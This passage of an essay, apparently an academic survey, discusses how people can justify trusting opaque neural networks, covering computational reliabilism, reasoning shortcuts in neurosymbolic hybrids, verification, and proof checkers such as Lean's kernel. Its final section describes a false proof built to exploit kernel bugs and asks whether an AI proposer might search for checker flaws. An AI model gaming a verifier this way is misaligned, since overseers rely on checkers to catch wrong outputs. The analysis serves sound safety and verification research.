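- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree
- the past successes and failures of the techniques used
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself

Their example of robustness analysis compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one tracking individual people and the other tracking populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second predicted that a larger share of the population would be infected, by 5–10%. This agreement is some reason to trust the predicted timing. But both simulations used the same starting conditions, so comparing them could not have exposed a mistake in those conditions.

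Put as an argument, the view is:

1. People are justified in believing a component's output if the component is reliable and they have good reasons to think so.
2. Tests, comparisons with other models, past performance and expert judgement can provide these reasons.
3. People can gather such evidence without following the component's steps.
4. Therefore people can be justified in believing the output of an opaque component.

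Computational reliabilists reject the third premise of the opacity argument, that only understanding or verification can warrant a claim about reliability. They accept the first, that AI components are opaque, and don't need to take a position on the second.

### Medicine, and a network that "recognizes" criminals

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the view to medicine. If an opaque program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, but this alone doesn't justify giving it. Suppose another program reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the program, and its failure rate isn't enough to determine which of them is right.

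Durán and Jongsma also argue that using a second program to explain the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second program is usually opaque too. This is fair, but their own view faces a similar regress. Durán and Formanek say that the methods used to show that a program is reliable must themselves be reliable, and admit that they can't say where this chain ends. In practice it often ends with something people can observe, such as whether a patient recovered. Durán and Jongsma also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that such algorithms are reliable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency.

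In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the view to algorithms in general and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicators". The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and the quality of the data. The second is how well an algorithm incorporates scientific knowledge, and the third is how well its outputs withstand debate and testing by the relevant community. None guarantees reliability, and their importance varies from case to case.

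Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without convictions, and the network was about 95% accurate. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán calls the network unreliable because it does well only on technical performance and has no connection with what psychologists and social scientists know about crime.

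He is right to reject the network, but his reason moves the view away from relying on track records. If a reliable algorithm is one that is usually right, the lack of a theory matters only if the 95% accuracy is a poor guide to other cases. Here it is a very poor guide. About 40% of the people in the photographs were convicted or wanted. Suppose the police use the network on 10,000 people, of whom 1% are criminals, and it is right about 95% of each group. It will flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 16% of the people it flags will be criminals. A tester could discover this by using a realistic sample, without any theory of crime.

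### Reliable over which inputs?

Durán says reliability is a propensity to be right over an appropriate range of cases. Somebody has to choose that range, which philosophers call the reference class, and a single output belongs to many reference classes. Suppose the driving network detects no pedestrian on a rainy night in the drier of the two towns described earlier. It misclassifies one image in 5,000 in that town, but one in 100 on rainy nights. Both figures are correct, but they support very different levels of confidence in this output.

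Always choosing the narrowest class doesn't help. Narrower classes contain fewer tests, and the narrowest contains only the image in question. A network that performs the same arithmetic every time has a reliability of either 100% or 0% on that image, and nobody can tell which without already knowing whether there is a pedestrian.

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, quoted in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025), argues that we need a method for determining this range before we can say how reliable a process is. One reasonable method is to start from the decision. A regulator approving the car for the whole town needs the town's error rate. A passenger deciding whether to watch the road tonight should use the rate for rainy nights, because she can see that it is raining and knows that rain matters. More generally, people can use the narrowest class of cases that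 they can recognize and that has been tested enough.

This method only works for differences that somebody has noticed. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, Durán reports, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. He concludes that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another. The evidence is imperfect, since a system that disagrees with local doctors may still be right, and journalists found that IBM had exaggerated the system's abilities.

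A clearer case is a network that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was accurate for the hospital records because doctors had given these patients more intensive care. If a hospital sent such patients home because of this prediction, they would lose the care that had made it accurate. The network was reliable only as long as doctors treated patients as before, rather than according to its output. Testing it on more of the old records would have confirmed its accuracy without revealing this problem.

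### Whether complexity defeats statistics

Scorzato thinks that the complexity of deep networks is a further problem. He points out that every estimate of a model's errors rests on assumptions, because infinitely many models fit any set of data but disagree about the next case. Scientists deal with this by comparing a model with its serious rivals, the models that offer the best compromises between simplicity and accuracy. If these give similar predictions, the uncertainty is small.

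Nobody can say which models are a deep network's serious rivals. Researchers don't know which details of its billions of weights, its starting weights or its training data affect its predictions, so they have to count all of them as assumptions. Slightly changing any of these details gives another model with about as good a claim to be a serious rival. This is why Scorzato thinks that assessing reliability requires interpretability. He calls a model interpretable if its assumptions are few and simple, even if a computer needs millions of steps to work out what follows from them.

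He also warns that a network's own confidence scores are a poor substitute for testing, because networks often assign more than 99% confidence to a wrong answer. He adds that researchers have reused a few collections of test images for years. An engineer may design her network around what she has read worked on those images, and testing it on them is then no longer an independent test.

Scorzato rejects relying on the success rate on test data because future data may follow a different distribution. But this problem comes from the inputs and would affect a simple model too. As with Symons and Horner's objection to software testing, the answer is to draw the tests at random from the conditions in which the component will be used. The number of tests needed then doesn't depend on how many weights the component has, and the tester doesn't have to compare it with any rivals.

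Complexity matters more when conditions change. The simple pendulum formula applies only to small swings, and a physicist who measures a swing of 90 degrees knows that she can't use it. The driving network has no comparable condition for an engineer to check, because nobody specified which features of an image it should use. Its failure rate may be accurate for the conditions in which the engineer tested it, but she may not notice when the car leaves those conditions. This gives Scorzato a good argument against extending a track record to new conditions, though not against measuring one.

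### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys raised a different objection in a 2020 talk. He argued that a single error can be bad enough to make people stop judging a system reliable, even though the error rate hardly changes. He called such errors "statistically insignificant but serious errors". Durán gives the example of a face-recognition system with an excellent record that identifies an innocent person as a criminal suspect. According to Humphreys, such a mistake can undermine the belief that the system really knows what it seems to know.

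Durán replies that the right response depends on what caused the error:

- **A random fault:** If the program doesn't repeat the error when someone runs it again under similar conditions, users can put it down to bad luck and go on relying on the program.
- **Changed conditions:** If the system fails because people have started wearing masks, users should suspend their judgement about masked faces until engineers have adapted it.
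- **The wrong indicator:** If a better indicator becomes available and undermines the old one, users must revise their judgement. Wu and Zhang, for example, should have looked beyond accuracy.
- **A missing indicator:** If nobody thought of the relevant problem, experts who debate and check the outputs may find it. Durán's example is NarxCare, a system that flagged a patient called Kathryn as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were in her name.

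The rerun test is not much use for a trained image classifier, which normally gives the same output for the same image, so almost all of its errors will count as systematic. A rocket launch cannot be rerun either. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight because software reused from Ariane 4 tried to store a velocity too large for the 16 bits available. Durán treats this failure as a case of a wrong indicator.

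The other remedies require someone to find out what went wrong, which doesn't always take the transparency that Durán wants to do without. Kathryn's records were enough to explain her case, and testers can find a problem with masks by comparing error rates for covered and uncovered faces. However, the Ariane investigators needed to know what the software did with the velocity. Durán's account of the mask problem also relies on knowing that the program measures distances between the eyes, nose and jaw, and nobody has a description like this of the driving network. His reply therefore depends on some knowledge of internals, at least for errors whose cause isn't visible from outside.

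A simpler reply, which needs no such knowledge, is to count serious errors separately. Suppose the face-recognition system has made 100,000 identifications without a serious error. By the rule for failure-free tests, this supports a claim of fewer than one serious error in about 33,000. If there has been one such error, the limit becomes one in about 21,000. A court that requires fewer than one in a million should not have relied on the system's record even before the error.

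Counting errors doesn't fully answer Humphreys, because a single error can also indicate where others are likely. When the husky classifier labels a husky in snow as a wolf, users have reason to suspect that it will mislabel other huskies in snow, whatever its overall record. They then have to test that suspicion or stop relying on the classifier for images with snow. They don't have to distrust it on all images, and Durán is right that if we required methods to be completely free of serious errors, we would have to reject every method.

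### Reasons within the user's reach

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, support computational reliabilism but argue that it should assess the whole process that ends in someone's belief, including how that person interprets the output, rather than the computer alone. If a robot's screen shows the label "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the system's weaknesses looks again. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for the developer and an unreliable one for the user.

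They also argue that the required level of reliability rises with the stakes. In a well-known example, someone remembers that her bank is open on Saturdays. Her memory may be reliable enough if depositing a cheque late would mean a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect what she knows or only what she should do. On either view, an assessor should require a lower failure rate, and stronger evidence of it, when the stakes are higher.

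Most users can't collect this evidence themselves. Schmidt and Blatt discuss a rescue robot that maps radiation levels for a police officer investigating a possible bomb laboratory. The officer has no time to run thousands of tests. Durán's 2026 definition counts a belief as justified if and only if a reliable system generated the output, and doesn't mention the user's reasons. Taken literally, this means the officer is justified in believing a map from a reliable system even if she has no idea whether the system is reliable, which was Norman's situation.

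Schmidt and Blatt propose that independent certifiers assess the system and that users rely on their testimony. The certifiers need a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, how they interact, the problems its developers expect and what they have done about them. Officers also need training. The map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so an officer in a contaminated laboratory has to know that it may miss radiation from other sources.

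Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilism requires some transparency. This concession is limited, because developers can describe a system's design and known weaknesses without being able to explain what any individual weight does. Certifiers can use that description to decide what to test, and still establish the failure rate by testing.

### Who can vouch for an opaque system

Koskinen's *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023) raises a problem for this division of labour. Scientists constantly use results that they can't check themselves. According to a widely held view, this requires them to trust their colleagues. Such trust is more than the reliance they place in a thermometer, because they can hold a colleague accountable. If a network is essentially opaque, no colleague understands everything it learned in training, so there is nobody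 whom others could trust to vouch for it.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies with the example of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. He argues that scientists don't have to trust the network, but it must be reliable for their purpose, and trustworthy researchers must have shown this with adequate tests.

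The best-known test was the 2020 round of CASP, a competition in protein structure prediction. The organizers gave competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had recently measured but not yet published. Independent assessors then compared the competitors' predictions with the measurements. AlphaFold2's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a typical error of about 2.8 ångströms.

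Several things made this test unusually informative. The answers were unpublished, so AlphaFold2 could not have learned them in training. The assessors could grade the predictions against physical measurements. The way natural proteins fold also doesn't change from year to year or in response to predictions, whereas pedestrians might change how they behave around self-driving cars. AlphaFold2 also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, which researchers can check against the measured errors.

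Even so, the competition could only include proteins whose shapes somebody had measured, so it provides less evidence about proteins that are hard to measure, such as those with long stretches that have no fixed shape. Laboratories have measured a few hundred thousand structures, whereas AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. Scorzato lists protein folding among the uses in which an independent check establishes reliability, but nobody has checked most of these predictions individually. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that they can still be scientific knowledge, because such knowledge belongs to science as a collective enterprise and no individual has to understand how AlphaFold arrived at its predictions.

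Ortmann's reply works for predictions like those in the competition. The assessors can vouch for the test, and others can blame them if they were careless. They can't give the assurance Koskinen finds missing, which would cover everything the network learned, but scientists can manage without it if they stay close to the tested cases. Peters (2024) adds in *Living with Uncertainty* that even science done entirely by humans involves some uncertainty, because any generalization from evidence may be wrong. He also argues, against Koskinen, that developers can be responsible for opaque systems.

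Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks whether scientists should treat a deep neural network as an instrument or as an expert. He argues that it resembles both, but that scientists have different reasons for relying on each, and that neither set of reasons applies to deep learning. People trust a thermometer, for example, partly because physicists know why liquids expand when heated, which gives them some idea of where it will stop working. They trust an expert partly because she has recognized training and can answer questions about her reasoning.

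AlphaFold2 has no established theory of this kind behind its predictions, and a biologist can't question it as she would a colleague. Trust in it therefore has to depend more on test results than trust in a thermometer does. For natural proteins, the results are good enough to justify that trust. The driving controller would need similar evidence from the roads where people will use it, but for driving on those roads there is no withheld set of correct answers to test it against.

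## Hybrid systems in which a neural network supplies the symbols

Engineers have no withheld set of correct answers for the driving controller, but they can reduce how much they need to test. If the network only recognizes things and a written rule determines the decision, people can read the rule and prove properties of it, and only the recognition needs a track record. This is the main argument for hybrid systems, and it assumes that the network's symbols mean what their names suggest.

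### Types of hybrid

In 2020 the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted hybrid designs into six types. As Renkhoff and colleagues describe them, they are roughly these:

- A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols, as in machine translation.
- A symbolic program uses a network as a helper. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, searches through possible moves and has a network judge the positions.
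- A network turns raw data, such as images, into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons with them.
- A network learns through training based on symbolic rules, such as one that simplifies mathematical expressions.
- Designers turn symbolic rules into part of the network's structure.
- A network calls a symbolic program when it needs one, for example to find the shortest path through a maze.

Renkhoff and colleagues complain that it is often hard to tell which of Kautz's types a system belongs to, and that some of the types' names sound the same when spoken.

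Lappin, in *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI*, divides hybrid systems more simply into those that inject symbols into a network, through its structure or training data, and those that keep the network and the symbolic program separate and pass labels between them. He finds little benefit in injection. Adding grammatical structure to the language model BERT, for instance, usually improved its accuracy by only 1% to 2%. He also doubts that injection makes a network more transparent, since the network still computes with the same nonlinear functions. He is more hopeful about keeping the two parts separate, as the driving controller does.

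### Learning concepts from final answers

DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, is perhaps the best-known tool for building systems like the controller. It extends a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. The programmer writes the rules, and a network supplies the probabilities of some of the facts.

DeepProbLog computes the probability of "stop" with the sum given earlier, over every combination of concepts that requires it. It is quicker to start from the only combination that lets the car go, which is neither a red light nor a pedestrian. If r is the probability of a red light and p the probability of a pedestrian, then

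P(stop) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p)

With r = 0.9 and p = 0.2, this gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, as before.

The only label for each training image is whether the car should have stopped. If it should have, the penalty is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. If it should have gone, the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. The training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty, and the formula determines how strongly it changes each concept. Raising r by 0.01 would raise P(stop) by 0.008, but raising p by 0.01 would raise it by only 0.001. So when the right answer is "stop", training mostly strengthens "red light", which already had the higher probability, even if the image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light.

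An image labelled "go" gives the network more information than one labelled "stop", because "go" means that both concepts are absent, while "stop" means only that at least one is present.

The sum gets longer as the number of concepts grows. BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes, has 21 yes-or-no concepts, so there are about 2.1 million possible combinations. DeepProbLog avoids listing them all by compiling the rules into a more compact formula, though for some sets of rules no compact formula is known.

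### The case for hybrids

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that purely neural systems have limits that may be impossible to overcome. People can't easily find out why a network made a prediction, and its predictions may violate safety constraints. They consider neurosymbolic systems the most promising approach for applications that must be explainable and trustworthy. Renkhoff and colleagues also see great potential for symbolic components to make verification and validation easier.

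Supporters are clearly right that a controller can't break the rule if it computes its decision through that rule, even on unfamiliar images. They also expect to use the concepts to explain decisions, combine them with new rules, and state safety requirements. These uses all require the concepts to have the right meanings. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that networks can learn something other than what their designers intended, and call this a current concern.

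### Twenty-six wrong ways to be right

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) introduced the term "reasoning shortcuts" for correct answers reached through wrong concepts. For the controller, we can count them.

Suppose the network always gives the same report in the same situation. There are four possible situations and four possible reports, so there are 4^4, or 256, ways to match reports to situations. The training answers rule out most of them:

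| True situation | Right action | Reports that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both |
| Both | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both |

This leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways, only one of which reports every situation correctly. The other 26 are shortcuts. One swaps the two concepts, so the network reports a pedestrian as a red light and vice versa. Another reports every danger as a red light and never reports a pedestrian.

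More training images of the same kind wouldn't help, because all 27 give the right action in every situation. If no training image showed a red light and a pedestrian together, the network could output anything in that situation. The count would then rise to 36, and in nine of these the car would drive on.

According to Marconato and colleagues' later review, if M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of ways to fit the training answers by M^M. With a third danger and the rule "stop if any is present", seven combinations lead to "stop", so there are 7^7, or 823,543, ways to fit the training answers.

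### When the rule changes

As long as the rule stays the same, the swap affects only the explanations. The car stops when it should, and tests of its actions give an accurate failure rate. But an owner who checks the log after the car stops for a child will read that there was a red light.

Suppose that a manufacturer puts the network in an ambulance and adds an exception that lets the vehicle pass a red light, but not a pedestrian, in an emergency. If the network swaps the two concepts, the ambulance waits at a red light on an empty road and drives on when a pedestrian is in front of it. The new rule is correct and as easy for a person to check as the old one, but checking it would not reveal the swap. Neither would the car's record, because a billion kilometres of correct stops are compatible with all 27 ways of reporting.

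Some shortcuts are still safe for pedestrians under the new rule. The ambulance never drives at a pedestrian if the network reports a pedestrian whenever there is one. The network has two ways to do this when the light is also red, and two when it isn't. It has three ways to report a red light alone, so 12 of the 27 ways are safe for pedestrians. In four of these, the ambulance always acts correctly, while in the other eight it stops needlessly at red lights when there is no pedestrian. In the remaining 15, it drives at a pedestrian in at least one situation.

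Similar problems occur in other kinds of learning. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which a program has to collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. Confusing the two does no harm in this game, but it could in another where only the gem is valuable.

### How often networks learn shortcuts

Even when shortcuts are possible, a network might still learn the right concepts. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested how often three kinds of hybrid learned shortcuts instead. One task was to say whether an odd number of three yes-or-no values were true. The network received the three values themselves as input, so it only had to pass them on. For each system, all 30 runs that did the task almost perfectly had learned a shortcut. On another task, adding two handwritten digits, 83% to 100% of the runs had learned one, even though the training data included every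 pair of digits.

The concepts can be entirely wrong while the answers are nearly perfect. When Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, one system scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. (These are F1 scores, which are high only if a system finds most cases and raises few false alarms.) These are DeepProbLog's scores on two other tasks:

| Task and training | Score on answers | Score on concepts |
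|---|---|---|
| Digits, from sums only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Digits, from products only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Digits, from sums and products | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving, from actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, from actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The driving results come from BDD-OIA, where the system chooses among moving forward, stopping and turning left or right. For some actions, it output the same combination of concepts regardless of the scene. Shortcuts account for only part of the low score of 39.4, because the concepts are also hard to recognize and some of the labels are poor. Even a network trained only on the concept labels scored just 60.3. The difference of about 21 points is a better estimate of how much training on actions alone lowered the score.

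### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in the training images. In the driving experiment, this recovered all of that difference, but the score on actions fell by about three points. Labelling is also expensive, and ruling out every shortcut may require labelled examples of every combination of concepts.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a version that uses prototypes and needs fewer labels. Developers label a few examples of each concept, and the network assigns a new image to the concept whose examples it most resembles. According to Marconato and colleagues' review, both full labelling and prototypes prevented shortcuts on several artificial benchmarks. On the driving data, researchers have tried these two remedies and two others, and none prevented shortcuts.

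Training on several tasks that share concepts also helps. If the controller were trained on both ordinary cars and ambulances in emergencies, only four of the 27 ways would fit both sets of answers. These four differ in whether the network distinguishes a pedestrian alone from a pedestrian at a red light. Adding a third task that depends only on the light, such as recording how long the car waits at red lights, would leave only the correct one.

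Developers have to choose the tasks carefully. A system that learns to add digits from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Marconato and colleagues state that asking for the products as well, 20 and 6, leaves only the correct reading. But the system could still swap 4 and 5, because the order of the numbers doesn't affect a sum or a product. A third example using 4 and 2 would leave only the correct reading of all four digits.

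Another remedy is to make the network process each object separately. When Marconato and colleagues did this in the two tasks with complete training data, no run learned a shortcut. This would in principle also work for the controller. If the "red light" report could depend only on whether there was a red light, and the "pedestrian" report only on whether there was a pedestrian, just one of the 27 ways would remain. But someone, or another network, first has to find the parts of the image that show traffic lights and people.

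Engineers can look for shortcuts before they train anything. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, and presents one program that searches for them exhaustively and another that removes them by adding constraints. The stopping rule has such a symmetry, since exchanging "red light" and "pedestrian" leaves it unchanged. If the search finds no shortcuts, then under certain assumptions any DeepProbLog system that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the right concepts. These assumptions include unlimited data and images that show the concepts unambiguously, so the guarantee gives engineers a reason to expect good concepts but does not measure the concepts a system has learned.

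### Knowing which concepts to doubt

Even when shortcuts remain, a hybrid can assign low confidence to the concepts they affect, but most report badly learned concepts with high confidence. A method called bears trains five to ten networks in a way that favours different shortcuts. One network might report every danger as a red light and another as a pedestrian. Both outputs lead to the correct decision to stop the car, but averaging them gives each concept a probability of about one half, a sign that users shouldn't rely on either. Developers can then focus their labelling on the concepts whose predictions vary most across the networks.

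A single network usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it gives each concept its own probability and the system treats the concepts as independent. Suppose an image shows something red that is equally likely to be a traffic light or a pedestrian in a red coat. The car should stop either way, but if the network assigns each concept a probability of 0.5, the formula gives the car only a 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 probability of having to stop, as if there were a 25% chance that the road was clear. To get the action right, the network has to assign at least one concept a higher probability than the image justifies. Marconato and colleagues cite a proof that most rules create this problem. Using several networks avoids it, and so does a newer method, NeSyDM, which fills in the concepts step by step so that one can depend on another.

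### Language models

Language models can also supply the symbols. Belle and Marcus describe systems in which a model translates a question into logical formulas and a separate program works out the answer. If the translation is wrong, the program answers a different question, even if its reasoning is perfect. Lappin reports a 2025 experiment by Duchnowski and colleagues in which two language models translated optimization problems, such as planning the shortest round trip, for the same solver. GPT-4o did much better with the solver than without it, but Llama 3.1 70B did not do well even with it. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that a good solver doesn't make up for poor translation.

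Marconato and colleagues' review, revised in August 2026, cites a closer parallel to reasoning shortcuts. In 2025, Stein and colleagues found that language models asked to produce both concepts and a program for solving a task sometimes invented badly grounded concepts but still answered accurately. Marconato and colleagues leave open whether these cases are reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because no fixed rule causes the ambiguity.

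A system that learns its rules as well as its concepts can also get the rules wrong. The review gives the example of predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data has every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A system could represent each digit as 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, and learn to subtract the second value from the first. It would be right on every training pair but would answer −1 for the missing kind. The concepts are correct but the rule is wrong, so labelling the concepts wouldn't fix the error.

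Developers might use large pretrained models to label concepts cheaply, since these models have probably learned to separate many everyday concepts. But studies cited in the review found that the models misidentify some basic visual concepts, so the labels would need checking too.

### How errors combine

Even when a network's concepts have the right meanings, it sometimes applies them wrongly. d'Avila Garcez argues that symbolic rules stop errors from accumulating. A network that answers a question in several steps may become less accurate with each step, whereas a chain of rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C" works equally well at any length.

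This is true of the rules but not of the facts they start from. If a conclusion depends on ten facts, each has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, then all ten are right with probability

0.99^10 ≈ 0.904

So a logic program that never makes a mistake would start from at least one false fact nearly 10% of the time. With 100 facts, that rises to about 63%.

The errors are rarely independent, because the same fog or dirty lens can affect several concepts at once. If each of the ten facts is wrong in 1% of images, the share of images in which all ten are right ranges from 90%, if no two errors ever occur in the same image, to 99%, if all ten facts are wrong in the same images. Assuming independence gives about 90.4%, which is nearly the worst case.

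The opposite happens when one correct report is enough. Suppose a car has two cameras, each of which misses one pedestrian in 100, and the car stops if either camera detects a pedestrian. If the misses are independent, both cameras miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 times. If fog causes all the misses and affects both cameras equally, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 times, so assuming independence would understate the danger by a factor of 100. An assessor therefore needs to know how the rule uses the facts as well as how accurate each fact is.

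### Verifying the whole system

A verifier can carry limits on the network's outputs through the logic. Bound propagation might show that, for every image within a small distance of a given one, the probability of a red light is between 0.85 and 0.94 and that of a pedestrian between 0.10 and 0.30. P(stop) rises with both, so its lowest possible value is

1 − 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.865

and its highest is 1 − 0.06 × 0.70, or about 0.958. This proves that no small change to the image could make the car drive on.

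The result depends on how the verifier writes the logic. If it instead bounds the three combinations that require a stop separately and adds the bounds, the range is 0.686 to 1.173, because the calculation allows r to be high in one term and low in another. This range is valid but too wide to prove, for example, that P(stop) stays above 0.8. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* also carries bounds from the network through the logic, and verified a safety property of a driving system this way.

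Such a proof covers small changes to one image, whereas people want to know that the car stops for pedestrians. This is the embedding gap, and adding a rule to the network doesn't close it. If the network has learned a shortcut, its "pedestrian" symbol may actually track red lights, and a proof that the car stops whenever the symbol is present would then show only that the car stops at red lights.

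Some researchers use another neural network to define the symbols. In what Marconato and colleagues call neuro-symbolic verification, a trained detector from a third party serves as the definition of a pedestrian. The verifier then tries to prove that the controller stops for every image in which the detector finds a pedestrian. This specification is precise, but only as good as the detector. If both networks fail to recognize people in wheelchairs, the proof may succeed even though the car won't stop for them.

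In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a guarantee that holds if certain assumptions are true, and engineers check that each guarantee satisfies the next component's assumptions. For the controller, the network's guarantee might be that it reports a pedestrian whenever there is one within 30 metres. The rule's guarantee is that the car receives the command to stop if the network reports a pedestrian, and the brakes' guarantee is that the car stops within 30 metres of the command. Together these guarantees imply that the car won't hit a pedestrian who was at least 30 metres away when the network first reported them.

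Engineers can prove the rule's guarantee and test the brakes. Nobody can prove the network's guarantee, but testing can support a weaker version of it. If the network reports the pedestrian in all of 2,995 randomly chosen images that contain one, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses the pedestrian in fewer than one in 1,000 such images. Using the proof about the rule, they can then claim the same limit on how often the system fails to issue the command to stop.

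Testing the neural and symbolic parts separately requires a clear boundary between them. Renkhoff and colleagues found that existing techniques can partly test and verify each part independently, but that some hybrids need new methods. For example, a network with rules built into its weights may have no point where an engineer can read off a concept and test it.

Testing the "pedestrian" concept requires labelled images of pedestrians, which cost more than a record of when the car stopped. However, 2,995 correct stops would support a claim only about the current rule. The concept test remains valid when the manufacturer changes the rule for ambulances, as long as ambulances meet the same kinds of pedestrians in the same conditions.

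## Hybrid systems in which a symbolic checker judges neural output

A hybrid can also work in the opposite order, with a network proposing an answer and a small symbolic program accepting or rejecting it. Suppose someone asks a network which two numbers multiply to 8,051, and it outputs 83 and 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying them, whether the network calculated the answer, memorized it or guessed.

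Put generally, the propose-and-check argument runs:

1. The checker is sound, so it never accepts an output that breaks the specification.
2. The specification says what people want.
3. People use only the outputs that the checker accepts.
4. Therefore the proposer's opacity does not affect whether the outputs people use are correct.

The argument doesn't promise that the network will propose anything useful, and it gives no reason to trust the network's unchecked answers.

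The reliability of accepted answers also depends heavily on the checker's soundness when the proposer is poor. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer, but also one in every 1,000 wrong answers. If half of the proposals are right, only about 0.1% of the accepted ones are wrong, but if one proposal in 1,000 is right, about half of the accepted ones are wrong, because there are far more wrong proposals to let through. A sound checker would accept no wrong answers in either case.

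### Seventeen million lines

A recent test of this argument concerns the Riemann zeta function. For numbers s above 1 it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers except 1. (A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part.) The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, which sets a tight limit on how unevenly the prime numbers can be distributed.

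On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. He published it as 175,187 files of code for the proof assistant Lean, about 17 million lines in all, without a paper explaining it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. No human has read it through (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026), and doing so at one line a minute, eight hours a day, would take 97 years.

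### What a kernel does

People and AI systems use Lean to write proofs that a computer can check. They usually leave out the small steps and write commands such as "simplify", which run large programs inside Lean that search for the missing steps. These programs produce a complete derivation, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. For example, if a step concludes B from "A" and "if A then B", the kernel confirms that both premises have already been proved or assumed and that the two A's match.

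Mistakes in the search programs do no harm, because the kernel has to reject a bad derivation wherever it came from. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, calls this separation of search from checking one of the design's main advantages. Lean was therefore a propose-and-check system before anyone connected a neural network to it.

### When the kernel was wrong

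De Moura wrote the postmortem because the kernel had accepted a false proof. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel, which in certain definitions never checked a parameter that the rest of the definition didn't use. An invalid expression in that position made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows.

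Cautious users also run a second, independently written checker. The usual choice, nanoda, accepted the false proof too, at least in a week-old version. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He considered the second checker a constant burden that fails when it is needed.

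De Moura replied that the false proof had needed two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. An OpenAI researcher then used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. This is good evidence that a second checker helps, but it would be wrong to multiply the two checkers' error rates, because someone had built the Collatz proof so that the old nanoda would accept the expression the kernel skipped. A capable proposer can search for bugs that ordinary users would hit only by accident, so the proposer's abilities do matter if the checker has any flaws. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to.

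Breitner's own remedy was a checker with a proof of its soundness. Claude wrote both the checker, called con-leche, and the proof, under his close supervision. The proof shows that if con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they all hold in some structure in set theory. No contradiction holds in any structure, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one.

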